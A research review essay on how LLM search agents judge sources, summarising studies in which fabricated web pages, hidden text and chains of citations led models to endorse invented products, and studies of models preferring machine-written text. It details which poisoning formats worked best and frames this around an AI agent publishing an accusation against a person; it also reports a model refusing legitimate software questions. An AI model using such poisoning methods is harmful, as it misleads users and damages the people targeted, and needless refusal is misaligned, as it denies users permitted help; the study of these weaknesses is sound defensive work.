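*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It finds that the chatbots strongly favour popular pages when choosing what to cite. The search engines they use also favour particular sites, so some of the selection happens before the model reads anything.

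This is compatible with earlier findings that AI search draws on obscure pages, because an agent can receive more obscure pages than a person would and still cite mostly the popular ones. Kirsten and colleagues found that 81% to 86% of the sites used by AI search systems were among the million most visited, against 89% for ordinary Google results. An uncited page may also influence the answer. Amani and colleagues traced a notable share of the chatbots' claims to search results that they hadn't cited.

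### A blog, a code-hosting site and a newspaper

These studies mostly concern news, products, hotels and papers, and none tested accusations against a real person, so applying their findings to Reyes or Shambaugh is inference.

An unknown agent's blog would probably start at a disadvantage, because it has no reputation and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave little weight to individuals. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama rated an unfamiliar site as low in credibility because it couldn't find any information about the site. It judged another site by its domain name and was wrong. An AI agent that registered a name like "softwareethicsreview.org" might therefore be rated more credible than one that blogged under its own name.

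The blog's disadvantage matters only if a better-known site also covers the accusation, and there may be no such site. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured a claim with any named source over one with none, and that most of them rarely chose to say that they couldn't answer. Reyes's rebuttal on her own website would have the same disadvantage as the blog.

GitHub is well known, and an agent might consider it especially relevant to a question about a programmer, but anyone can post there. Song and colleagues treated everything under one domain as a single source. If an agent does the same, it could trust a stranger's comment more because of the software projects on the same site. MJ Rathbun's complaint and Shambaugh's replies on GitHub would both benefit. An AI that posted its accusation there instead of on a blog might gain credibility without adding any evidence.

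A newspaper repeating the blog's accusation would make the biggest difference, because the claim would then appear twice, once in a source that models tend to favour. In one of Schuster and colleagues' tests, a government agency contradicted a social media account. Showing the models the account's claim twice made all 13 favour it, even though both copies came from the same account. Using two different accounts that agreed had only a slightly larger effect. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

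Those copies were identical, whereas a good newspaper article would include Reyes's denial and say where the accusation came from. No one has tested whether an agent would still treat such an article as confirmation, though Germain suspected that his BBC article had helped his hot-dog claim in this way.

### When favouring known sources is sound

When we can't check a claim ourselves, it makes sense to trust a source with a good record. Suppose the accusation against Reyes initially has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If a careful newspaper would publish 60% of true accusations like this and 3% of false ones, its report multiplies the odds by 20 (60/3), making them 20 to 9, or about 69%. If an unknown blog would publish 60% of true accusations and 30% of false ones, its post only doubles the odds, to 2 to 9, or about 18%. An agent would therefore be wrong to give both pages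 the same weight.

But if the newspaper only repeats the blog, and would have done so whether or not the accusation was true, its report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 18%. An agent that raises it to 69% because the newspaper is respected is giving the newspaper credit for checking it didn't do. To avoid this, the agent would have to trace the claim back to where it first appeared.

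Reputation should also count for less when better evidence is available. If a shop's prices are generally low, it is reasonable to guess that its price for a particular item is low too, until the page shows both that price and a competitor's. It is harder to defend choosing an item that visibly fails a requirement because it comes from a familiar shop, though a buyer might reasonably care about returns or delivery without mentioning them. For an accusation about code, the better evidence would be the project's history, which records who submitted what.

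An institution can also be the less reliable source on a particular point. An agent that always favoured Ars Technica over Shambaugh's personal blog would have repeated the invented quotations. Schuster and colleagues argue more broadly that marginalised people can be more credible than institutions about some matters. Like Khan and colleagues, they decline to say which sources models should favour.

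## Thirteen models tested on fabricated search results

An agent that can't trace a claim to its origin has to decide from the search results whether to repeat it. Chen and colleagues measured how often 13 models decided wrongly when some of the results were fabricated. Their test, SearchGEO, always includes the false pages in the search results, so it measures only what the models do with them.

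### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. One was about which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. For each question they saved real Google results, invented a product or service, and had GPT-5.4-mini write pages recommending it. These pages replaced either the first result or the first three in a list of ten. If a model ran a follow-up search on something clearly different, it got only real results.

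Each model answered every question seven times, once with real results and once with each of six kinds of fabrication, for a total of 308 cases per model, 264 of them with fabrications. The first two kinds used text hidden from human visitors, which was worded as an instruction to the AI in the first and as a fact in the second. In the third, the search snippet contained a claim that wasn't on the page. The fourth presented a single page as the work of an institution or expert. The fifth and sixth used three pages each. In the fifth, three apparently unrelated sources recommended the product. In the sixth, a review cited a supposed authority, and a forum post cited both.

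GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether each final answer endorsed the product. A recommendation with a caveat, such as "consult a professional", still counted as an endorsement. After the researchers corrected one judging error, none of the 572 answers based on real results endorsed an invented product, so the fabricated pages caused the endorsements.

### Endorsement rates

The table shows how often each model endorsed the invented product, overall and for the three most effective kinds of fabrication:

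| Model | All six kinds | One false authority | Three agreeing pages | Chain of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
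| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall figures depend on the mix of fabrications. Half the cases used hidden text or misleading snippets, which rarely worked. Over the three kinds in the table, Gemini 3 Flash's average is 55%. A model with no endorsements in 264 cases could still have a true endorsement rate of up to about 1%, or somewhat more because the cases reuse the same 44 questions.

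Cheaper models did worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 33 of the products, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none. A recruiter on a free plan could therefore unknowingly get a less careful answer about Dana Reyes than one who pays.

Hidden text persuaded Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3% of cases when worded as an instruction and in 18.2% when worded as a fact. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse suspicious instructions, but that fabricated evidence contains no instruction to refuse. An accusation against Reyes would also contain no instruction.

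Some answers moved towards the false claim without endorsing it. The researchers scored this shift from 0 to 1 by comparing each answer with the same model's answer to the real results. Among answers that did not endorse the claim, 15.0% shifted by at least 0.3 after a chain of citations. The rate was 2.5% after hidden instructions, which had almost no effect on average, so a rate that low may just be random variation between answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate across all kinds of fabricated results was 3.0%, which is weak evidence that the pages influenced it at all.

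### False agreement among pages

To find out why several pages worked better than one, the researchers varied the number of pages and their position for Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the product in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two apparently independent sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single authority's page two or three times made almost no difference. Those copies also displaced real pages from the results, so the loss of real pages probably doesn't explain the increase.

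The position of the pages in the list seemed to matter little. Three agreeing pages led to endorsement in 77.3% of cases when they were at the top, 63.6% when they were in the middle and 76.7% when they were at the bottom. But with about 44 cases in each group, the test could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

The result for repeated pages appears to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating a social media account's claim made models favour it over a government agency's. But the models in that study were given two conflicting claims about something fictional, while Gemini could recommend any number of real products. Repetition may matter more when a model has little other information.

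*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether the number of publishers matters when the number of reports stays the same. Agents saw three reports that all relied on the same unsupported assertion. They wrongly treated it as verified 78.3% of the time when the reports came from several publishers and 75.0% when they came from one, a difference that could be chance. The experiment used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and its error rate with one publisher was already so high that it had limited room to rise. Still, the result suggests that Chen and colleagues' extra sources may have worked because they gave Gemini more differently worded reports to read, not because the reports came from more publishers. If so, an accuser could gain nearly as much from three posts on one blog as from posts on three separate sites.

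One remedy is to show a model only one report from each group of copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tried this with four models that judged whether to accept claims in a simulated news stream. It reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. But the copies have to be recognised first, and comparing the wording caught none that a language model had reworded. Checking whether a report named any new people, places or organisations separated reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of the naturally occurring reports that shared a source. Reworded versions of the post about Reyes might therefore be easier to detect than a journalist's article based on it.

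### Warnings and their costs

Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security advice. It told models to examine sources, treat web content as potentially hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. Endorsement fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

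The prompt did not protect Gemini 3 Flash against chains of citations (65.9% before, 68.2% after). One likely reason is that a model looking for two or three independent sources will find three fabricated pages that look independent. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), which tested ten agents, also reports that defensive prompts made agents check more, but that agents that had already adopted a false claim rarely abandoned it after checking.

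The software around a model also affects how often it endorses products. When the researchers ran the same three models in OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, endorsement fell for DeepSeek and MiniMax. But Gemini 3 Flash endorsed false authorities' products in 59.1% of cases, up from 27.3%. The researchers didn't establish which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

Models can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations. With only real search results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions sensibly. Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way of adding to it was legitimate. When three fabricated pages recommended an add-on that didn't exist, Claude always rejected it, while GPT-5.4-mini always gave the command to install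 it. Across three such systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 fabricated add-ons, despite its near-perfect record on the main questions.

Claude did not make this mistake with all software. It rejected none of eight ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on could only read information, Claude stopped calling the software illegitimate, but it still usually failed to give a useful answer.

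A warning can cause the same problem in a more trusting model. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on false notices that asked for payments, passwords or changes of plan, and on matching legitimate ones. When given a simple warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on fewer of the false notices (7%, down from 29%) but also fewer of the legitimate ones (48%, down from 89%). An agent this suspicious might ignore the post about Reyes but also dismiss her rebuttal.

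Models can also recognise that a source is untrustworthy and still act on it. Without a warning, the five models in that study carried out the harmful request in 27% to 99% of the cases where they had just rated the notice untrustworthy. So a chatbot that calls a blog unreliable may still include the blog's claims in its recommendation.

### How models rated their own answers

Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers to the consumer IT questions from 0 to 1, much as a recruiter who doubts an answer might ask the chatbot whether it's credible. GPT-5.4-mini also rated the same answers as an outside auditor. Neither rating prompt mentioned that any search results might be false.

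The models gave their own answers lower scores when those answers endorsed the invented product, but not nearly as low as the auditor did. Those answers averaged 0.61 from the models and 0.30 from the auditor, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the other answers.

Self-preference alone would probably have raised both sets of ratings by similar amounts. A model that finds an invented product plausible enough to recommend may find it plausible again when it rates the recommendation. Part of the gap may also reflect differences between the models doing the rating, because the most easily fooled models wrote most of the altered answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none.

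### Tests with a single false page

SearchGEO's rates are low compared with those in an earlier study. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one AI-written page to real search results in 300 test cases covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and planted instructions. In 90.5% of trials, GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer that the page was designed to cause. GPT-5 did so in 18.4%.

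These models are older, but the cases were also harder. The researchers kept a case only if its false page had already misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Selecting cases this way makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it raises the rates, so we can't tell from the two studies how much models have improved.

They do agree on several points. Models differed greatly in both. Position made little difference to GPT-4.1-mini, which failed in 94.6% of trials with the false page first and 90.5% with it last. Reminding the model that some sites might be unreliable did little, but having GPT-4.1-mini screen the pages beforehand roughly halved the failures. It could recognise some bad pages when screening was its only task, yet it relied on pages of the same kind when answering a question.

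More searching also helped in Dong and colleagues' tests. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 74.3% of trials when it could stop before using all nine searches, and in 36.7% when it had to use all nine. Extra searches would help Reyes less if no page contradicted the accusation.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is closer to her situation. The researchers generated four small artificial webs of invented people, organisations and events, so models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly. When the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results, its accuracy fell to 18.2%, even though several truthful articles were available and the model could keep searching. This compares a false article in first place with no false article, so it doesn't contradict the finding that position matters little.

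These results contrast sharply with GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in SearchGEO. The models, questions and scoring all differ, but prior knowledge may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied on prior knowledge. Prior knowledge of the leading password managers gives a model good reason to ignore an unfamiliar one, but the model has no such knowledge about Reyes.

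### GPT-5.4-mini and its own pages

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fabricated pages but endorsed only two of the 264 fabricated claims, which suggests that models don't simply trust text from their own family. Gemini 3 Flash, from another company, endorsed 83, so a preference for its own family's writing can't explain its errors.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, with new product names, and showed them to GPT-5.4-mini. It remained resistant, and they report that at most one case changed. The appendix doesn't give the sample size. More importantly, GPT-5.4-mini was the only reader in this check, and it rejects nearly everything, so the results can't show much about whether it prefers one author over another. Gemini 3 Flash would have been more informative, since it endorsed enough products for a change of author to raise or lower its endorsement rate.

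Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini, which was more easily fooled. It failed in 66.6% of trials with pages it had written itself and 71.0% with pages by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-235B also failed slightly more often with Gemini's pages (30.6%) than with GPT-4.1-mini's (29.2%), so Gemini's pages may have been slightly more convincing in general. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that GPT-4.1-mini favoured its own writing.

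This evidence counts against strong self-preference. It is much weaker evidence about sympathy for AI authors in general, because the models in SearchGEO were not told that an AI had written the pages. People had also edited the pages to remove signs of machine writing, such as recurring phrases, clustered publication dates and reused author names. This editing was sensible, because models might otherwise have rejected the pages for looking mass-produced, but it also made another AI's work harder to recognise.

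The models may have preferred the style of machine-written prose, since much of it remained after editing. Testing for this would have required matching pages written by people about the same products, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe any. The real search results can't serve as that comparison because they recommended different things.

The same gap affects a study in which AI agents mislead one another through the web. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had some agents promote 540 invented claims in messages and in articles that other agents could find by searching. Agents that accepted a claim then published articles supporting it. Acceptance reached 96.0% in the worst case and barely fell after the original promoters stopped. The agents clearly believed claims from other agents, but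 because every article promoting the false claims came from an agent, we can't tell whether the same claims from people would have spread less.

Kanaan and colleagues found that three models rated AI-written narratives almost as credible as genuine public information, with gaps of only 0.4 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Two of those models also rated real news and debunked claims, and scored them more than two points apart. The researchers checked 150 of the AI-written narratives and found 114 true and none demonstrably false, so the small gaps don't show that the models trust machine writing too much.

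Another concern is that GPT-5.4-mini, the judge in SearchGEO, might have overlooked endorsements in its own answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rechecked a sample of those answers and agreed with its judgments every time. But the 264 attack cases included only two endorsements, so the check provides little evidence of how reliably the judge recognises them.

### From products to people

SearchGEO's targets were all invented products and services. A model can reject an unknown supplement by recommending an established one, and it can treat the lack of any other mention of the supplement as a warning sign. When a recruiter asks about Reyes, the model has no such alternative to recommend, and a lack of other pages wouldn't suggest that the accusation is false.

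Models may also be more careful about accusing a named person than about recommending an antivirus program. Their caution varied by subject in this test. Across all 13 models, chains of citations led to endorsement in 65.7% of consumer IT cases but 18.2% of finance cases. The rate for accusations could be below or above that range, and SearchGEO's results don't show which.

The post about Reyes probably most resembles the condition with one unsupported page. A single false authority worked in 14.2% of cases on average, but those pages claimed expertise that an unknown agent's blog wouldn't have. However, Germain's hot-dog page shows that one unsupported page can be enough when nothing else covers the subject. If two other sites then publish their own versions of the accusation, the situation starts to resemble the condition with three agreeing pages, even if nobody intended to coordinate.

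## Whether models prefer machine-written text when authorship is hidden

Unlike SearchGEO, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used matched pairs of human and machine text. The pairs covered 459 products, scientific papers and films, and five language models chose between the two versions without being told who wrote either. The models usually chose the machine-written version, and for products they did so far more often than people did.

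### How the experiment worked

Laurito and colleagues used human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site (sales listings), 100 scientific papers (abstracts) and 250 films (Wikipedia plot summaries). They had five models write their own descriptions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

For products, GPT-4 first reduced each listing to a list of features, and the models wrote from that. For papers, the models received everything except the abstract, and a word limit because their abstracts otherwise ran two or three times the original length. For films, they received only the title and year, so the summaries may differ in content as well as style, since a model had to reproduce the plot from training data and could get it wrong.

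The same five models then acted as assistants making a choice. An earlier version of the paper, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the wording of two prompts. In the product prompt, a client wants a decision, and the model must pick one option "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical" in all of them. In the paper prompt, the model picks whichever paper is more suitable for a literature review. For films, the models recommended one to buy. The models answered in their own words, a second query extracted each choice, and trials without a clear choice didn't count.

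### The effect of order

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders.

Balancing the order of the options stops a habit of picking the first one from looking like a preference for machine text, but the habit can still make a real preference look weaker than it is. In the researchers' example, a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it picks the machine's version 90% of the time. Overall, it picks the machine's version 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58), which looks like a weak preference.

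Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the experiment's public data and found that Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions over people's 63% of the time. Among products where it made the same choice whichever description came first, the figure was 83%. Some results also varied between runs. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while the number of trials without a valid choice rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. The published figure is 70%.

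### Results by model and subject

The 2025 paper compares the models' choices with those of human research assistants, who judged only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

| Items | Machine version by | Models chose it | People chose it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
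| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

According to Żatuchin, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so the averages for products reflect a preference that all five shared.

The 2024 version tested a slightly different set of models and gives separate figures for each. These are the rates at which they chose the machine's version:

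| Model choosing | Products, GPT-4's text | Products, GPT-3.5's text | Papers, GPT-4's text | Papers, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 62% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 74% | 70% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 64% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 70% | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83% | 64% | 79% | 64% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 84% | 67% | 71% | 61% |
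| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% | 52% | 50% |

The smallest model showed almost no preference, but it picked the first product 68% of the time, which could have hidden a preference. Which model wrote the text mattered a lot. Every model, including GPT-3.5, favored GPT-4's descriptions more than GPT-3.5's.

### The comparison with job discrimination

Laurito and colleagues based their design on studies of discrimination by employers. In one by Carlsson and Rooth (2007), Swedish employers received identical job applications under either a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding name. Only the name changed, so it must have caused any systematic difference in the replies. Laurito and colleagues wanted to draw the same kind of inference about "humans as a class". (Other researchers have since tested models on résumés.)

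The parallel is imperfect because changing the name on an application leaves the rest of the text the same, whereas here the whole text changed. The researchers reply that the model had to choose a product rather than a piece of writing, and the product was the same. A model that keeps choosing the machine-written version is either treating the prose as evidence of a better product, which it usually isn't, or following a preference unrelated to its task. They count this pattern as discrimination if it has an impact and correlates with who presented the item but with nothing else relevant to the choice.

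The researchers describe two ways the bias could harm people. If companies use models to sort through pitches, people may have to pay for a chatbot's help to compete, which the researchers call a "gate tax". More speculatively, businesses run by AI agents might come to deal mostly with one another. The researchers also caution that models may be penalising signs of a writer's class, race or nationality, which human prose can contain and machine prose lacks, rather than human authorship itself.

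The experiment forced models to choose between products that were the same, so it doesn't show that a model would pick a worse product because a machine had described it. When the products are the same, a client loses nothing if the assistant picks the one with the machine-written description. But the seller who wrote their own listing loses the sale, and would keep losing sales if every assistant chose the same way.

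### Is the machine's version simply better?

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that some of the apparent bias could be a response to quality, because language models write fluently and concisely and people's descriptions may have seemed less polished even with the same information. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write their listings and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. Their stronger answer was that they had defined the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's.

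Models chose GPT-4's abstracts over the human-written ones 78% of the time, and people chose them 61% of the time. Those rates are 28 and 11 points above the 50% expected if neither version had an advantage. Quality, as people judge it, could therefore account for 11 of the models' 28 points, or about two-fifths of their preference. By the same calculation, it could account for all of the models' preference for GPT-3.5's film summaries. It can't explain the models' choices between product listings, because people preferred the human-written ones.

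The human figures are uncertain because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each type of item. Laurito and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. With so few people, one or two with unusual tastes could move an average by several points.

People could also say they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose. In the paper's 2024 version, people judging GPT-3.5's abstracts chose the machine's text 114 times and the human's 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The paper reports the machine's share as 46%, which includes those 35 answers in the total. Excluding them, as the researchers did with the models' invalid trials, gives 53%. If the 2025 figures include a similar share of no-preference answers, excluding them would reduce the 11-point difference for these abstracts to about three points and the 17-point difference for GPT-4's abstracts to about 11. The difference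 for GPT-4's product descriptions would still be about 50 points.

The subtraction also assumes that people would notice any real sign of quality in the prose. That is reasonable for a shopping listing but less certain for a paper's abstract, which is a sample of its authors' writing, as the 2024 version acknowledges.

Yu also suggested that models might favour machine text because they have learned what effective communication looks like. Kulveit and colleagues replied that "effective" means little unless the audience is specified. If machine prose works better on machines than on people, that is the risk they set out to study. They accepted, though, that their results could reflect a preference for style, through a "halo effect" in which a familiar AI style makes the product seem better.

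### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Some related studies tested newer models, but on different tasks and with mixed results.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-8B, choose between human-written and machine-written summaries of articles. They kept the summaries to around 100 words and counted a preference only when a model chose the same summary in both orders. All nine models rarely chose the human-written summary. The preference for machine text held even when a model with only one billion parameters wrote the summary, which makes it less likely that the models were choosing the better summary. But Fang and colleagues didn't ask people to choose, so the machine summaries may still have been better. In most of the models, the preference weakened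 when the two summaries shared more phrases. We'd expect this whether the preference depends on style or on which points a summary includes.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares people's ratings of short stories with a language model's. Both rated 100 stories by people and 100 by five models for 11 qualities, such as creativity and surprise, without seeing who had written them. People gave the machine stories significantly higher ratings for two of the qualities, while the model did so for all 11.

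Statistical significance exaggerates the contrast here, because the model gave nearly every story close to full marks and its scores varied very little. On creativity, it gave machine stories an average of 5.00 and human stories 4.90, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.11 in people's ratings. That comparison shows no bias by Laurito and colleagues' definition, although 5.00 is the maximum, so the model couldn't have rated the machine stories any higher. But the model's gap was larger than people's for nine of the 11 qualities, including novelty, where it was 0.70 against 0.15.

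In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing literary texts with no author named chose the AI's text about half the time (49.5% to 50.5%, depending on the version of the test). Models therefore don't always prefer machine-written text, and a result for product listings may not apply to a blog post.

### Does a model favour its own writing?

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, is narrower than a preference for machine text in general. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by a person or another model. They asked the model either which summary was better or which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own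 summary with 73.5% accuracy. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were over 90% accurate, and the better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or counting vowels, followed the same trend.

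Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. During training, the model saw two summaries and learned to answer with the number of the one it had written. When it was then asked which summary was better, it still had to answer with a number, and it may have kept picking its own out of habit from the training.

A rival explanation is that models prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them. Wang and colleagues also proposed this for retrievers. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Żatuchin, found that models give such text higher scores whoever wrote it. A model's own text tends to be very predictable to that model, so it would score well even if the model didn't recognise it.

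The two explanations predict different preferences. Suppose a model assigns a perplexity of 4 to its own summary, 5 to another model's and 9 to a person's. If perplexity matters, the model should slightly prefer its own summary to the other model's, and clearly prefer both to the person's. If only recognition matters, it should favour its own and treat the other two alike.

Some of the evidence fits the perplexity account. When Panickssery and colleagues had models rate summaries one at a time, the models generally scored people's summaries below those by other models, as well as below their own. Tutone and colleagues found that their model gave more predictable stories higher ratings on all 11 qualities. But this correlation is only weak evidence that predictability caused the higher ratings, because machine-written stories could be more predictable and also be rated higher for some other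 reason.

### Separating the two preferences

In Laurito and colleagues' study, the same five models wrote the machine descriptions and made the choices, so the data can help separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for any machine's text. Żatuchin arranged the results for each type of item in a table with a row for each model as writer and a column for each model as chooser. In the five cells on the diagonal, a model chose between its own text and a person's.

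Some models write more appealing text than others, and some choosers like machine text more. Since each row and each column contains exactly one diagonal cell, these differences cancel out if we subtract the average of the other 20 cells from the average of the diagonal:

own-model premium = average of 5 diagonal cells − average of 20 other cells

The premium is 1.3 points for products (78.8% − 77.5%), −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. For all three combined, it is 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the choosers to the writers, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The combined data had a 97% chance of revealing a true premium of five points, but could easily have missed one of three points or less.

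The models' shared preference is much larger. They favored GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business. However, the analysis uses public counts that reproduce all 75 published figures.

A model can also favour its own answer because the answer is right. According to Żatuchin, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that when strong models preferred their own answers on questions with checkable answers, they were right to do so in most cases.

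*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified self-preference. It compares how often a model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally poor one from a similar model. Suppose a model chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and the similar model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only five percentage points count as self-preference, because the other 35 reflect the model's inability to tell which answer was right. According to Żatuchin, about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference still count under this measure.

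*Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares a model's scores with those of independent "gold" judges. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced the measured self-preference by a third to a half, so style seems to account for much of it. But the gold judges were also language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), so this method would miss any preference for machine prose that all language models share.

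Models also differ in whether they favour their own text. Żatuchin cites a test by Yang and colleagues (2026) of 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it. Models can also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no model scored its own text, but Żatuchin reports that models scored text from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.

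### What would help an unrelated agent's post

Self-preference would help MJ Rathbun's post only if the employer's search agent ran on the model that wrote the post, or on a closely related one. The operator switched MJ Rathbun between several companies' models, so a match would depend partly on luck. A preference for machine-written text that many models share could help the post with many different search agents, and Laurito and colleagues have stronger evidence for this preference than for self-preference.

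The preference for machine-written text may shrink when an agent is looking for facts. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that models preferred their own text when judging style, but not when using retrieved passages to answer factual questions. Wan and colleagues had similarly found that the perplexity of passages had at most a small effect on which one convinced a model.

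An accusation against Dana Reyes and her rebuttal disagree about what happened, unlike two descriptions of the same product. An agent that can check the project's history doesn't need to rely on prose style. If it finds no evidence either way, its position is closer to that of Laurito and colleagues' models. A polished machine-written accusation might then have an advantage over a rebuttal that Reyes wrote herself, though none of these studies tested that.

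### Could the models guess the author?

None of these experiments shows sympathy, because none of the texts named an author, but the models may have worked out the author for themselves. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 72 models can do this when asked. GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4 version in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, was 55% accurate at telling human prose from machine prose, only slightly better than the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. This makes it less likely that recognising the author explains the 2025 results, but doesn't rule it out, because Laurito and colleagues' models saw both versions side by side, and GPT-4 was fairly good at recognising its own summaries in pairs.

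Current models are much better at this. Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate overall, and it recognised machine prose 81% of the time when the ideas had come from a person. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A search agent with this ability could identify the author of an unsigned accusation from its prose. However, Desai and colleagues didn't test whether models do this without being asked, or whether identifying the author changes their conclusions.

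Anyone repeating Laurito and colleagues' experiment with current models could ask each model afterwards who it thought had written each version. But it would take a label test to separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the style.

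## Whether models trust a text more when told an AI wrote it

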